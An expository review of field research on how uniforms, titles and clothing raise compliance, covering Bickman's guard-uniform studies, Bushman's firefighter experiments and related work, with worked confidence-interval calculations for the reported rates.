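# Uniforms, Titles and Official-Looking Documents: Field Evidence on Obedience to Symbols of Authority

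## What authority symbols are and how their effect is measured

People often do what a stranger asks because the stranger wears a uniform, uses a title or sends an official-looking letter. These authority symbols are visible or audible marks of authority that a person can show without holding the authority itself. Social psychologists have measured their effect in everyday settings such as streets, often by making small requests of people who did not know they were in an experiment. In one such request, described in Robert Cialdini's *Influence*, a young man stops a pedestrian, points to someone standing by a parking meter fifty feet away and says, "He's overparked but doesn't have any change. Give him a dime!" The young man sometimes wears street clothes and sometimes a security guard's uniform.

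The effect of a uniform is the share of people who comply with a request from someone wearing it but would have refused the same person in ordinary clothes. Leonard Bickman designed the guard-uniform studies in *The Social Power of a Uniform* (1974) around this comparison. When a man in a guard's uniform tells pedestrians to give a dime to someone at a parking meter, some refuse, and some of those who pay would have done so whatever he wore, because they are generous or feel sorry for the person at the meter. The share who pay therefore can't be used alone to measure the uniform's effect.

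### Compliance, obedience and persuasion

Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, define compliance as acquiescence to a request. The request may be open, as when a charity collector asks for money at the door, or implicit, as when a political advertisement praises a candidate without mentioning a vote. Either way, the person recognises that someone wants a particular response. Compliance doesn't depend on the person's private opinion, so a pedestrian who gives the dime while thinking the guard is a bully has complied as much as one who gives it gladly.

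Obedience is a special case of compliance, but researchers define it differently. Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, define it strictly as deciding to go along with a legitimate authority's demand despite seeing it as immoral and feeling conflicted about it. Few people who hand over a dime for a stranger's parking would meet that definition, since hardly anyone thinks doing so is wrong. Writers on the street experiments use the term more loosely. Cialdini, for example, says that pedestrians "obeyed" the man in the guard costume. In this broader sense, obedience is compliance with an instruction from someone whom the person takes to be an authority. The broader sense fits the field evidence better, but a high rate of obedience to a trivial instruction is poor evidence of what people would do if the instruction troubled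 them.

Persuasion differs from compliance because it changes what a person thinks. Stanley Milgram's laboratory subjects obeyed an experimenter's orders to give what they took to be painful electric shocks, but, as Cialdini and Goldstein point out, they remained opposed to those orders in feeling and attitude. The difference can affect what people do later. A driver who moves a car because a guard says so may park in the same spot tomorrow, but one who has come to believe that the car was blocking a fire exit probably won't. Most street experiments record a single act and nothing after it, so they measure compliance but not persuasion.

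### Power, and the signs of it

In 1959 the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven sorted the sources of one person's influence over another into five "bases of power", and Raven later added a sixth. Suppose someone wants a driver to move a parked car. A neighbour who offers twenty dollars for the space has reward power. A tow-truck operator who will otherwise haul the car away has coercive power. A marshal clearing the street for a race has legitimate power, which rests on the driver's belief that marshals have a right to give this instruction. An engineer who warns that the road surface is about to collapse has expert power, because the driver assumes that engineers know more about roads. A friend whom the driver admires and wants to resemble has referent power. A passer-by who points to the street-cleaning notice on the lamp post has informational power, the base Raven added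 later, because the driver responds to what is on the notice, no matter who points it out.

Real authorities usually hold several of these bases of power at once. A police officer has legitimate power and, for many orders, coercive power. A doctor's instructions draw on expertise and on a place in the hospital's chain of command. Cialdini and Goldstein report that later researchers grouped the bases by source, with expert power classed as "soft" because it comes from personal qualities such as credibility, and legitimate power that derives from a hierarchy classed as "harsh" because it comes from an existing social structure. An impostor, meaning a person or system that displays an authority symbol without being entitled to it, can exploit either kind, but hierarchical power looks especially easy to fake because the impostor only has to appear to belong to the organisation.

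In a 1972 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, the sociologists Joseph and Alex described the uniform as a device that helps complex organisations mark their boundaries and keep members to their goals. It represents the group, reveals some statuses while concealing others, suppresses individuality and, most relevant here, certifies legitimacy. ArtsJournal's *whats our uniform*, which summarises the article, explains the idea of the uniform as a "certificate of legitimacy". An organisation usually issues the uniform through its own hierarchy, so the wearer appears to be its authorised agent, someone who will keep to its norms and has mastered its essential skills. Strangers can therefore treat the uniform as a sign that an institution they already know vouches for the wearer.

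A bank can check a certificate with whoever issued it, but a pedestrian stopped by someone in uniform has a few seconds and no one to call. Anyone who can buy or sew the uniform can therefore claim the authority it represents.

Cialdini divides symbols of authority into titles, clothes and trappings. Titles such as "Doctor", "Judge" and "Professor" take years to earn, but anyone can adopt one instantly. Clothes include guards' uniforms and well-cut business suits. Trappings are possessions that go with high position, such as jewellery and expensive cars.

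Suits and guards' uniforms are both classed as "clothes", but they signal different kinds of authority. A guard's or firefighter's uniform shows role authority, which belongs to a particular job and suggests which instructions the wearer may give. A suit or a luxury car shows status authority, a general social standing that does not suggest any particular instructions.

One way to distinguish these symbols from real power (the ability to reward, punish or enforce) is to ask what the person using them could do if someone refused. A police officer can sometimes issue a fine or make an arrest. A genuine security guard can remove someone from the building he guards, but on a public pavement he has about as much power over a stranger's parking as any other passer-by. A research assistant dressed as a guard can do nothing if someone refuses.

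A pedestrian may hand over the dime because he expects trouble from the guard (coercive power, which the guard does not actually have) or because he thinks guards have a right to give such orders (legitimate power). An observer sees the same behavior in both cases. One way to tell the motives apart is to have the requester leave after giving the instruction, so that he cannot see or punish anyone who ignores it. If fear of a penalty drives compliance, fewer people should comply once he has gone. Bickman's guard-uniform studies of 1974 included a test of this kind.

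### How an experiment isolates the symbol

In the simplest field experiment, a confederate (a member of the research team playing a role that the subjects believe is real) makes a request of many strangers. The wording, the place and the person asking stay the same, and only the symbol changes. The version without the symbol is the control condition. Added compliance is the compliance rate with the symbol present minus the control rate, in percentage points.

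Chance or a fixed rotation has to decide which version each passer-by meets. A confederate who chooses for himself may approach friendlier-looking people on days when he feels foolish in a costume. If the guard works the morning rush and the civilian works the lunch hour, the experiment compares commuters with people who have time to stop. A random list prevents both problems, and strict alternation mostly does, provided that the confederate cannot skip anyone. The researchers also have to count people who walk past without stopping. If more people stop for a guard than for a civilian, leaving out those who walked past makes the two remaining groups different before anyone has heard the request.

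Holding the words constant is important when measuring a uniform's effect. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of Milgram's experiment and found that obedience was separately associated with the experimenter's legitimacy and with whether he gave an explicit direction. If a guard gave orders and a civilian made polite requests, they would differ in both respects, and the effect of the wording would be attributed to the uniform.

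The same man may behave differently in the two outfits even when he follows a fixed script. Civile and Obhi (2017), in *Students Wearing Police Uniforms Exhibit Biased Attention toward Individuals Wearing Hoodies*, found that pictures of people in hoodies distracted students in police-style uniforms. These were small laboratory tests of attention, which is very different from giving orders in the street, but they make it plausible that a costume affects its wearer too. A confederate may stand straighter or speak more firmly when dressed as a guard, without noticing. Street experiments can't easily rule this out, because the confederate always knows what he is wearing. Letters and recorded messages avoid this problem. For example, a researcher can print the same text with and without a seal.

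The choice of control also affects how a difference in obedience can be interpreted. If people obey someone in a guard's uniform more often than someone in street clothes, the reason might be the guard's authority, or merely that a uniform looks tidy and suggests its wearer has a job. A second control wearing a uniform without authority, such as the milkman's outfit in Bickman's design, helps to separate the two explanations.

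A study with no control condition cannot measure added compliance. Suppose that 70 per cent of pedestrians obey a guard in uniform. If 65 per cent would have obeyed the same man in a sweater, the uniform added 5 points; if 10 per cent would have, it added 60. Most accounts of successful impostors have the same gap, because they report that a victim complied with a false policeman but cannot show what the victim would have done if the man had worn no badge.

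An experiment by Götz and colleagues shows why a control condition matters, although it varied the order and not a symbol. The experimenter told volunteers to drop live beetles into a grinder, which had a hidden double bottom that kept the beetles safe. Of the 23 people who received a plain instruction, 22 (96 per cent) went through with it. Of the 22 whom the experimenter reminded that the decision was theirs, 7 (32 per cent) did. The plain instruction therefore accounts for about 64 percentage points of the 96 per cent, since 32 per cent of people went through with it even when the experimenter left the choice to them.

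### A worked example

Suppose a confederate asks 120 pedestrians to move to the other side of a bus stop. He wears a guard's uniform for 60 of them, and 42 move (70 per cent). He wears plain clothes for the other 60, and 24 move (40 per cent). Added compliance is 70 − 40 = 30 percentage points.

Another 120 pedestrians would have given slightly different figures, so the 30 needs a margin of error. The University of Saskatchewan's *Comparing Proportions* gives the usual formula. For a 95 per cent interval, the margin is

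1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/60 + 0.40 × 0.60/60), or 1.96 × √0.0075, which comes to 0.17. The interval therefore runs from 13 to 47 points. If researchers ran the whole experiment again and again and computed an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true difference.

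So even a fairly clean result on 120 people doesn't show whether the uniform made a modest difference or a very large one. Quadrupling the number of people halves the margin of error. With 20 people in each group and the same two rates (14 of 20 against 8 of 20), the interval runs from about 1 to 59 percentage points. With 240 in each group, it narrows to roughly 21 to 39.

The simple formula is an approximation, and it can mislead when groups are small or rates are near 100 per cent. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Improved confidence limits for comparing two independent binomial proportions* also reports the statistician Robert Newcombe's finding that the simple interval is biased when the difference is close to zero or to 100 points. For the beetle experiment, the simple formula gives an interval of 43 to 85 points, while the alternative Newcombe recommended gives about 37 to 80. Both intervals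 support the same conclusion.

Added compliance also depends on the compliance rate in the control condition. If 90 per cent of people will tell a stranger the time, a uniform can add at most 10 percentage points. When the increase is small for an easy request and large for an awkward one, the difference may reflect the requests more than the symbols, so it helps to know the compliance rates with and without the symbol as well as the gap between them.

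### Shortcut or judgment

Cialdini traces the effect of symbols with no real power behind them to the habit of deferring to authority, which is usually sensible. A society with a widely accepted system of authority can organise production, trade and defence in ways it otherwise couldn't, and it teaches its children to respect that system. Parents and teachers know more than children and control their rewards and punishments, and employers and judges later take over much the same position. Obeying such people is beneficial so often that checking each instruction seems a waste of effort. "We don't have to think; therefore, we don't," Cialdini writes. People then respond to whatever usually accompanies authority, so a fake symbol works as well as a real one.

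Cialdini's favourite illustration is a television commercial in which the actor Robert Young, known for playing the doctor Marcus Welby, warned viewers about caffeine and recommended a decaffeinated coffee. The coffee sold very well, although everyone could have known that Young had no medical training. As evidence that a cue alone can produce compliance, Cialdini cites an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer in which people asked to jump the queue for a library photocopier. Sixty per cent of those in the queue agreed when given no reason, 94 per cent when given a real reason (being in a rush) and 93 per cent when given an empty one (having to make some copies). However, the experiment involved no authority, and the favour required little effort. Cialdini also acknowledges that other findings by Langer show many situations in which people do not respond so mechanically.

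In a rival account, people use more judgment. A pedestrian who sees a guard has some idea of what guards are for and considers, perhaps in under a second, whether a guard may make this kind of request. This is compatible with French and Raven's scheme, since they held that legitimate power normally covers a limited range of matters. Telling people to keep back from a doorway is well within a guard's range, while telling them to pay for a stranger's parking is near its edge or past it.

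Researchers who study obedience in the laboratory have a related dispute about why people obey. Milgram thought that obedient people enter an "agentic state", in which they stop feeling responsible for what they do. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead for "engaged followership", in which people go along because they identify with the scientific purpose that the experimenter represents. Götz and colleagues found evidence in earlier work that fits poorly with both accounts. In their second experiment, people who complied reported more agency and responsibility after they believed they had killed the beetles, which is hard to reconcile with Milgram's account. This is less of a problem for Cialdini's account, which is meant for ordinary cases and holds that people rarely agonise over an authority's demands.

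The shortcut and the judgment of fit may be compatible, because a judgment that people have made hundreds of times can become automatic. But they predict different results. If the symbol alone triggers compliance, a guard's uniform should raise compliance about as much for an odd request as for a fitting one, provided both leave equal room for an increase. If people judge the fit, the increase should shrink as the request moves further from a guard's job, and eventually vanish. Researchers cannot tell the two explanations apart by testing a single request, even on many pedestrians, so they have to vary the request as well as the costume.

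## Bickman's guard-uniform studies of 1974

In the first of Bickman's two field experiments, assistants dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard stopped adults in Brooklyn, New York, and gave each one of three orders. The second tested whether people would still obey the guard if he did not stay to watch. Bickman then used two questionnaire studies to ask college students about similar encounters. The fieldwork is somewhat older than the 1974 article, since Kornblith cites it under the dates 1971 and 1972 in *Symbolic Aspects of the Uniform* (1975), a doctoral dissertation at the City University of New York.

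### Three costumes and three orders

Bonsor, in *Situational Factors Research (OCR GCSE Psychology)*, a revision note for British pupils, reports a sample of 153 pedestrians aged 18 to 61. Each pedestrian saw one costume and heard one order, which makes nine groups of about 17 if the groups were equal.

Four men of similar build gave the orders, dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard. The civilian wore a sports jacket and tie, so neatness alone is unlikely to explain any advantage the guard had. The milkman wore white and carried milk bottles. The guard wore a police-style uniform with a badge and insignia, but no gun.

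The orders were blunt and did not include the word "please", according to Oxford Open Learning's *Obedience*, a lesson from a British A-level course. Vaia's *Bickman Obedience Study*, an online study guide, describes the explanations given with the orders.

- **The bag.** The requester told an approaching pedestrian, "Pick up this bag for me!" If necessary, he explained that he had a bad back.
- **The dime.** The requester pointed out a man at a parking meter and ordered the pedestrian to give him a dime, adding that he had no change himself. Oxford Open Learning prints the order as "Give me a dime!", but Cialdini's "Give him a dime!" fits the set-up better, because the money was for the man at the meter.
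- **The bus stop.** The requester told someone waiting alone that they had to stand on the other side of the pole, and pointed to a "No standing" sign that was really meant for drivers. He explained that this was a new law and that the bus wouldn't stop for them where they were.

The researchers counted pedestrians as obeying if they picked up the bag or moved to the other side of the pole. For the dime request, they counted anyone who offered the stranger change or tried to find some. This rule is generous because patting one's pockets can also be a polite way to refuse.

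Oxford Open Learning considers the bag the best test of blind obedience because the other two orders came with reasons. However, the bad back was also a reason, and it made the order an appeal for help, so some people may have picked up the bag out of sympathy. The civilian and the milkman could have drawn the same sympathy, so the costumes can still be compared, but the guard's compliance rate doesn't measure obedience alone.

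### How many people obeyed

Vaia gives the following rates. The last two columns are subtractions, in percentage points.

| Order | Civilian | Milkman | Guard | Guard minus civilian | Guard minus milkman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the bag | 36% | 64% | 82% | 46 | 18 |
| Give a dime | 33% | 57% | 89% | 56 | 32 |
| Move at the bus stop | 20% | 21% | 56% | 36 | 35 |

The guard came first every time. The dime order has the largest gap between guard and civilian, 56 points, and shows how uncertain these figures are. With 17 people in each group, the margin of error is

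1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11/17 + 0.33 × 0.67/17)

or 1.96 × √0.0188, which comes to 0.27. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from 29 to 83 points. The groups cannot all have held exactly 17 people, because no whole number out of 17 rounds to 89 per cent. Groups of 18 would fit both rates (16 people and 6 people) and would give almost the same interval, 29 to 82. Newcombe's method, which copes better with small groups, gives about 24 to 74. The uniform almost certainly made a difference to the dime order, but it may have added a quarter of the pedestrians or nearly three quarters.

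Overall, the milkman's rates did not differ significantly from the civilian's, and Vaia concludes that a uniform has to convey considerable social power to affect obedience, but the data are less decisive. Averaged over the three orders, 47 per cent obeyed the milkman and 30 per cent the civilian. If all nine groups were equal in size, the interval for that difference runs from about 0 to 35 points, so the white uniform may have added nothing or a good deal. The guard's average rate was 28 points above the milkman's, with an interval of about 11 to 45, and 46 points above the civilian's. The comparison with the milkman is therefore a safer estimate of what a guard's authority added.

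The three orders also allow a rough check on whether people judge how well a request suits a uniform. If they do, the guard's advantage over the civilian should have been largest at the bus stop, where his order was closest to a guard's ordinary work. Instead, it was smallest there and largest with the dime. This fits Cialdini's shortcut account, but the difference between the two advantages is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 40, so the result hardly counts against the idea that people judge whether the request suits the uniform.

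The order of the three situations changes when the guard is compared with the milkman, and the guard's lead is largest at the bus stop. The milkman's uniform raised compliance by 28 percentage points for the bag and 24 for the dime, but only 1 at the bus stop. This suggests that perhaps any respectable uniform helps a man who asks for a favour, while only a guard's helps one who claims to know the law, but the groups were too small to test the idea.

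Other accounts of the experiment give much lower rates. *The Roots And Perception Of Police Uniforms* (2020), an article on the menswear site Put This On, reports that 38 per cent obeyed the guard, 14 per cent the milkman and 19 per cent the civilian. Seneca Learning's *Variables of Obedience* has the same figures for the guard and the milkman. Both sources present these as rates for the whole experiment, although retellings sometimes give them for the bag request alone. The guard's 38 per cent cannot be an overall rate for the results in the table, where his lowest rate was 56 per cent.

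The lower figures may count only people who obeyed at once, before the requester explained himself, but neither source mentions this. In his abstract, Bickman gives no percentages and reports only that people complied more with the guard than with the other two. The higher set looks more credible because it is broken down by order and its dime rates are close to those Cialdini reports from the second experiment. If the lower set is right, the guard still did twice as well as the civilian, but his uniform added 19 percentage points rather than 46.

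### The guard who walked away

For the second experiment, the researchers moved to another part of Brooklyn and kept only the dime order, the guard and the civilian. Bonsor puts the sample at 48 adults with an average age of 46. After giving the order, the requester either stayed nearby or left. Cialdini writes that when he left, he turned a corner and was out of sight by the time the pedestrian reached the meter. Bickman found that leaving did not affect the guard's power. According to Cialdini, 92 per cent of pedestrians obeyed the guard after he had left, and 42 per cent obeyed the civilian.

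Two costumes and two versions make four groups, with 12 people in each if the groups were equal. Eleven out of 12 is 92 per cent and 5 out of 12 is 42 per cent, so Cialdini's contrast is probably based on 24 pedestrians. Twice as many people would produce the same percentages, so he may instead be quoting rates for both versions combined. With 12 in each group, the 50-point difference has a confidence interval of 18 to 82 points by the simple formula and about 12 to 73 by Newcombe's.

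Even so, this is a more demanding test than the first experiment. Nearly everyone went to the meter, although a pedestrian who only wanted to get away from the guard could have agreed, waited for him to turn the corner and walked on.

The finding that surveillance made no difference calls for more caution. If 11 of 12 people also obeyed the guard who stayed, the confidence interval for the effect of his staying would run from about −28 to +28 points. There was also little room for an increase, because 92 per cent of people obeyed the guard who left and his staying could add at most 8 points. Most people evidently didn't need watching to give away a dime, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of being watched.

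### From surveillance to legitimacy

Bickman concluded from "a logical analysis of social power" that the guard's power most likely rested on legitimacy. His argument can be filled in by eliminating French and Raven's other bases of power. The guard offered no reward. He could punish only disobedience he discovered, and people obeyed after he had gone, so coercion does not explain their obedience. Few pedestrians would have admired a passing guard enough to want to resemble him, which rules out referent power. Guards have no special knowledge of who should pay for parking, which rules out expertise. The civilian gave the same information in the same words, so information cannot explain the difference between them. That leaves legitimacy, the belief that a guard has a right to give orders.

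The weakest step in the argument is the inference the experiment was designed to support, that pedestrians obeyed for reasons other than fear of punishment. The guard could come back after turning the corner. The man at the meter was still there, and for all the pedestrian knew, he could call the guard or describe whoever had ignored the order. The pedestrian had also received the order face to face, and may have agreed or set off before the guard was out of sight. Someone who has learned over many years to avoid trouble with people in uniform may also obey out of habit, without working out whether this guard can still see him. The guard's departure may do little to weaken that habit, even though it lowers the risk of punishment.

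The costume makes this worry more serious because some pedestrians may have thought they were dealing with a police officer, who has real power to punish them even after they walk away. Kornblith describes the costume as similar to a policeman's uniform and notes that police were annoyed because people confused guards' uniforms with theirs. But the guard carried no gun. Kornblith distinguishes the uniform, which symbolizes authority by convention, from the gun and nightstick, which are direct signs of force. By that distinction, the costume displayed authority but not the means to enforce it.

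Milgram's experiments make Bickman's result harder to interpret. In the basic version, 65 per cent of volunteers went on to the highest shock. According to the Open University, only 20 per cent did so when the experimenter left and a man in plain clothes took over, and the results were similar when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. He had the same authority on the telephone as in the room, and no more power to punish than Bickman's guard. Obedience can therefore depend on someone's presence for reasons other than fear of a penalty, such as the embarrassment of refusing him to his face. A drop in obedience after the guard left would not have proved coercion, and the lack of a drop may show only that a dime was too small a sum for his presence to matter.

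Another experiment from the same year suggests that surveillance matters only in some relationships. *Compliance with rules* (1974) tested college students under "correspondent" and "noncorrespondent" conditions, which roughly meant whether the interests of the rulemaker and the individual aligned. Surveillance had an effect only in the noncorrespondent conditions. A pedestrian who was mildly willing to help a stranded motorist had little conflict of interest with the guard, so by this finding the dime order was unlikely to show an effect of surveillance.

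The test doesn't rule out expertise as an explanation either, because a person who trusts a guard's knowledge will still trust it after he leaves. It is plausible that guards know nothing special about dimes, but the experiment didn't check this. It is not very plausible that people at the bus stop saw guards as having no special knowledge. The requester there claimed that a new law was in force, and people might reasonably expect a guard to know more about that than a man in a sports jacket.

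A related explanation is trust. When a stranger orders people to give money to another stranger, the two look like swindlers working together. A guard's uniform makes that seem less likely, and a milkman's does too, to some extent. Pedestrians who were willing to help but suspicious of the civilian could therefore have given the money when the guard told them to, without thinking he had any right to command them. Bickman's conclusion remains a reasonable guess, but the surveillance result supports it only by making one alternative explanation, the fear of being caught on the spot, less likely.

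### What students expected

The questionnaires could have provided direct evidence of legitimacy but did not. According to Bonsor, students in the first considered 29 situations, including the three from the street. They did not rate the guard as significantly more legitimate than the milkman or the civilian, and they judged some of the new situations more legitimate than the original three. In the second, 189 students at Smith College, a women's college in Massachusetts, predicted what they and other people would do if given the orders from the street experiment. According to Vaia, students indicated that the uniform wouldn't affect them and thought they were more likely to pick up the bag than to obey either of the other orders.

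This is a problem for the elimination argument, because the students did not think the guard had any greater right to give orders. The students may have differed from the pedestrians, whose average age in the second experiment was 46, or people may respond to a uniform on the street in a way they cannot report when they consider it at a desk, as Cialdini's shortcut account would predict. Or legitimacy may not be why the pedestrians obeyed. The questionnaires cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody asked the pedestrians why they had obeyed.

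Bickman and Cialdini describe the students' views of the guard differently, but their reports can be reconciled. Bickman writes in his abstract that the students saw neither more power nor more legitimacy in the guard than in the other two. Cialdini reports that they expected 63 per cent of people to obey the guard and 50 per cent to obey the man in street clothes. Students might expect people to obey a guard slightly more often without thinking that he had any greater right to be obeyed, and the 13-point difference may have been too small to be statistically significant.

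Whether the difference is significant depends on how the researchers calculated the percentages. If a third of the 189 students judged each costume, and the figures are the shares who expected people to obey, the margin of error is about 17 points and the difference is not significant. If each student guessed a percentage and the figures are averages, the margin would probably be narrower, and the two reports would be harder to reconcile.

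The students' main error was to underestimate the effect of the uniform. They predicted 50 per cent compliance for the man in street clothes and 63 per cent for the guard, but the actual rates were 42 and 92 per cent. They expected the uniform to add 13 points, when it added 50, or 56 by the first experiment's dime rates. The true effect is uncertain because there were so few pedestrians. An effect of 13 points is just inside Newcombe's interval for the second experiment but well below his interval for the first.

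People had also badly underestimated obedience in Milgram's laboratory. Oxford Open Learning reports that none of the professionals, students and teachers Milgram asked beforehand expected anyone to go above 195 volts, but 65 per cent of the volunteers went to 450. They might have been wrong about the experimenter's authority, the laboratory setting or ordinary people's willingness to hurt someone. Bickman's comparison is more precise because the students predicted fairly well how pedestrians would treat a stranger, but were wrong when the stranger wore a guard's uniform.

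### Who gave the orders, and what they cost

Each requester knew which costume he was wearing, and Oxford Open Learning lists tone of voice and personality among the things that are hard to control in such a study. Vaia adds that the requesters may have been selective about whom they approached. Using four men gives some protection against one man's manner deciding the result, provided that all four wore every costume. If each man wore only one, the effect of the costume could not be separated from the effect of the man wearing it.

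The requesters were young white men, and a uniform may not increase obedience as much for everyone who wears it. Kornblith interviewed 120 police officers, security guards, nurses and nurse's aides, half of them Black and half white. The white respondents felt more strongly that their uniform increased public support for them. Kornblith took this to mean that her respondents saw race as overriding the occupation that the uniform represented. She did not measure how often strangers obeyed the wearers, but their impressions are a reason to doubt that a Black guard would have received the same 89 per cent compliance in early-1970s Brooklyn, where both field experiments took place.

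All three orders were also very easy to obey, and none required more than small change and a minute's effort in either experiment. In Oxford Open Learning's view, the pedestrians were probably puzzled, suspected they were breaking a rule they hadn't heard of, and obeyed because they had nothing to lose. Paying a dime or moving to the other side of a pole ends such an encounter faster than arguing does. The obedience rates are therefore a poor guide to how many people would obey a guard who asked for twenty dollars or told them to do something they thought was wrong.

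## Later street experiments with uniforms, suits and expensive cars

Bickman's civilian wore a jacket and tie, so the guard-uniform studies compared a guard with a respectable-looking man and did not test the effect of a smart appearance by itself. Brad Bushman tested this in 1982 and published the results in *Perceived symbols of authority and their influence on compliance* (1984). A confederate stopped 150 pedestrians, pointed to a young man beside a parking meter (Bushman himself) and ordered them to give the man a dime. The same confederate wore three outfits, which Wilson (2017), in a column for the *New Zealand Listener*, describes as greasy overalls with holey sports shoes, a crisp business suit, and a blue shirt and hat with the badge of the local fire station.

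### The firefighter, the suit and the overalls

When the man was dressed as a firefighter, 82 per cent of the people he stopped gave him a dime, compared with 50 per cent when he wore the suit and 45 per cent when he wore the overalls. Bushman also recorded how quickly people gave the money and asked them afterwards why they had done it. His percentages fit groups of 49, 50 and 51 people, which add up to 150, and the counts below are calculated from those group sizes.

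| Requester's clothes | Stopped | Paid | Gave kindness as the reason | Gave a reason classed as "unquestioned obedience" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overalls | 49 | 22 | 11 | 5 |
| Business suit | 50 | 25 | 4 | 12 |
| Firefighter's uniform | 51 | 42 | 4 | 27 |

Compliance was 32 percentage points higher with the firefighter's uniform than with the suit (95 per cent interval about 15 to 50), and 37 points higher than with the overalls (20 to 55). It was 5 points higher with the suit than with the overalls (−15 to 25). Role authority (the uniform) therefore clearly raised compliance, while status authority (the suit) may have had no effect or one too small to detect with 50 people per group.

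Firefighters have no more to do with parking meters than guards do, and arguably less. If pedestrians had considered whether the order suited the uniform, the uniform should have had little effect here. Its large effect favours Cialdini's shortcut account, but people may also have trusted a firefighter more.

People also obeyed the firefighter faster. Among those who paid, 85 per cent did so within 30 seconds when he gave the order, against 23 or 24 per cent for the other two outfits. This is better evidence than the reasons people gave, because the researchers timed it themselves. People would pay quickly if they were using the uniform as a mental shortcut, but also if they simply had fewer questions for a firefighter than for a man in dirty overalls. Pedestrians who stopped to ask questions were not necessarily deliberating about authority. Men and women complied about equally, and people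 over 30 complied more often than younger ones.

### A woman in an unfamiliar uniform

Bushman's second experiment, published in 1988, used a woman as the confederate. *The Power of Uniforms!!* (2014), a post on Propaganda for Change, a blog by psychology students at the University of Warwick, describes the procedure. The confederate stopped 150 adults in St. Louis, Missouri, who were alone and had not seen the previous encounter, and told them to give a nickel to a man who was "overparked". She wore an old yellow T-shirt with brown trousers, business dress, or a uniform with a "Manchester Explorer" patch on the sleeve. Two observers watched unobtrusively.

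She got a coin from 36 of 50 people (72 per cent) in the uniform, 24 of 50 (48 per cent) in business dress and 26 of 50 (52 per cent) in the T-shirt. The rate was 20 points higher in the uniform than in the T-shirt, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 39 points, so this experiment alone is barely enough to show an effect.

The smaller effect in this experiment, 20 points compared with 37 in the first, doesn't establish that people defer less to a woman. The difference of 17 points has a margin of error of about 25, and Bushman had changed the uniform and the coin as well as the sex of the requester. The laboratory evidence doesn't support that conclusion either. Petrova (2026) reports in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* that people in a repeat of Milgram's experiment followed harmful orders from a woman as readily as from a man.

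Few pedestrians can have known what the "Manchester Explorer" on the patch was, so few could have linked the wearer to an institution they knew. Wilson calls the outfit "non-specific but militaristic". If it worked, people were responding to the general look of a uniform, which an impostor can supply without copying any real organisation.

Combining the two experiments gives a more precise estimate. When the experimenter wore a uniform, 78 of 101 people (77 per cent) gave a coin, compared with 49 of 100 for smart business dress and 48 of 99 for casual or shabby clothes. Compared with casual or shabby clothes, a uniform raised compliance by about 29 percentage points (interval 16 to 42), and business dress made almost no difference (interval about −13 to 14).

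### What people said after paying

The reasons in the table seem to show that people paid more often out of obedience, and less often out of kindness, when the man telling them to pay wore a firefighter's uniform. Half of those who obeyed the man in overalls said they had wanted to help, compared with only a tenth of those who obeyed the firefighter. More of the firefighter's group said, in effect, that they had paid because he told them to.

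The results for the suit cast doubt on the reasons people gave for paying. Only three more people paid when the requester wore a suit rather than overalls, yet the number who gave kindness as their reason fell from 11 to 4 and the number who gave obedience rose from 5 to 12. The same young motorist needed a dime in both cases. A simpler explanation is that people paid for much the same mixture of reasons each time and then chose an explanation to suit the requester's clothes, although the suit may have made some people obey while putting off a similar number who would have paid out of kindness. The 1988 experiment had the same pattern. Unquestioned obedience was the most common reason given for business dress as well as for the uniform, although business dress had not raised compliance at all.

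Retellings disagree about the suit. According to Wilson, most people who paid when the man in the suit told them to said it was the right thing to do, as did most who paid for the man in overalls. The shares in the table convert into whole numbers of people, which suggests they come from a real count.

In the 1988 study, the person asking people for their reasons was also the man who had just taken their coin, and few people would tell him that they had paid to get away. Even an honest answer of "because he told me to" could reflect fear, trust or a belief that his order was legitimate. The reasons given in Bushman's study therefore leave the source of a uniform's power as unclear as Bickman's experiments did.

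### Where a suit did make a difference

Other experiments found that status alone had an effect. The oldest, *Status Factors in Pedestrian Violation of Traffic Signals* (Lefkowitz, Blake and Mouton, 1955), had a man cross the road against the signal while other pedestrians waited. More of them crossed against the signal when he did than when he waited or was absent, and more followed him when his clothes suggested high status than when they suggested low status. Time magazine reports that three and a half times as many people followed him in a suit as in a work shirt and trousers. That ratio doesn't show how much compliance the suit added. Rises from 2 to 7 per cent and from 20 to 70 per cent would both fit it, but the first adds 5 percentage points and the second 50.

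Guéguen and Pichot (2001) repeated the jaywalking experiment in France in *The Influence of Status on Pedestrians' Failure to Observe a Road-Safety Rule*, but their study is not reliable evidence because of problems since found in Nicolas Guéguen's work. A journal retracted his study of high heels in 2019 after an inquiry by his university found "serious methodological weaknesses and statistical errors", according to Retraction Watch's *In 2014 a study claimed high heels made women more attractive* (2019). In the same year Darnon and Klein (2019), in *Expression of Concern Regarding Six Articles by Dr. Nicolas Guéguen*, warned that the data in six more papers might be unreliable. His study of women in red clothing was retracted in 2022, and Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* (2025) reports five further retractions, of papers on subjects such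 as touch and hair colour.

The university cleared Guéguen of wrongdoing. But Nick Brown, one of the two researchers who exposed the problems, told Retraction Watch that they affect dozens of papers, "perhaps even a hundred or more". That is enough reason to set aside both the jaywalking paper and a widely repeated 2009 study in which women smiled back far more often at a man dressed as a firefighter, whether or not a journal has acted on either paper.

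Smart dress has also helped people who asked politely. Judd, Bull and Gahagan (1975), in *The Effects of Clothing Style upon the Reactions of a Stranger*, sent a man posing as a market researcher to a railway station on two evenings to ask people, "Would you be willing to answer some questions?" When he dressed smartly on the first evening, 85 of 150 people (57 per cent) agreed. When he wore untidy clothes on the second, about 50 agreed, or roughly a third. That count is approximate because the printed figures for the second evening add up to 144 people instead of 150.

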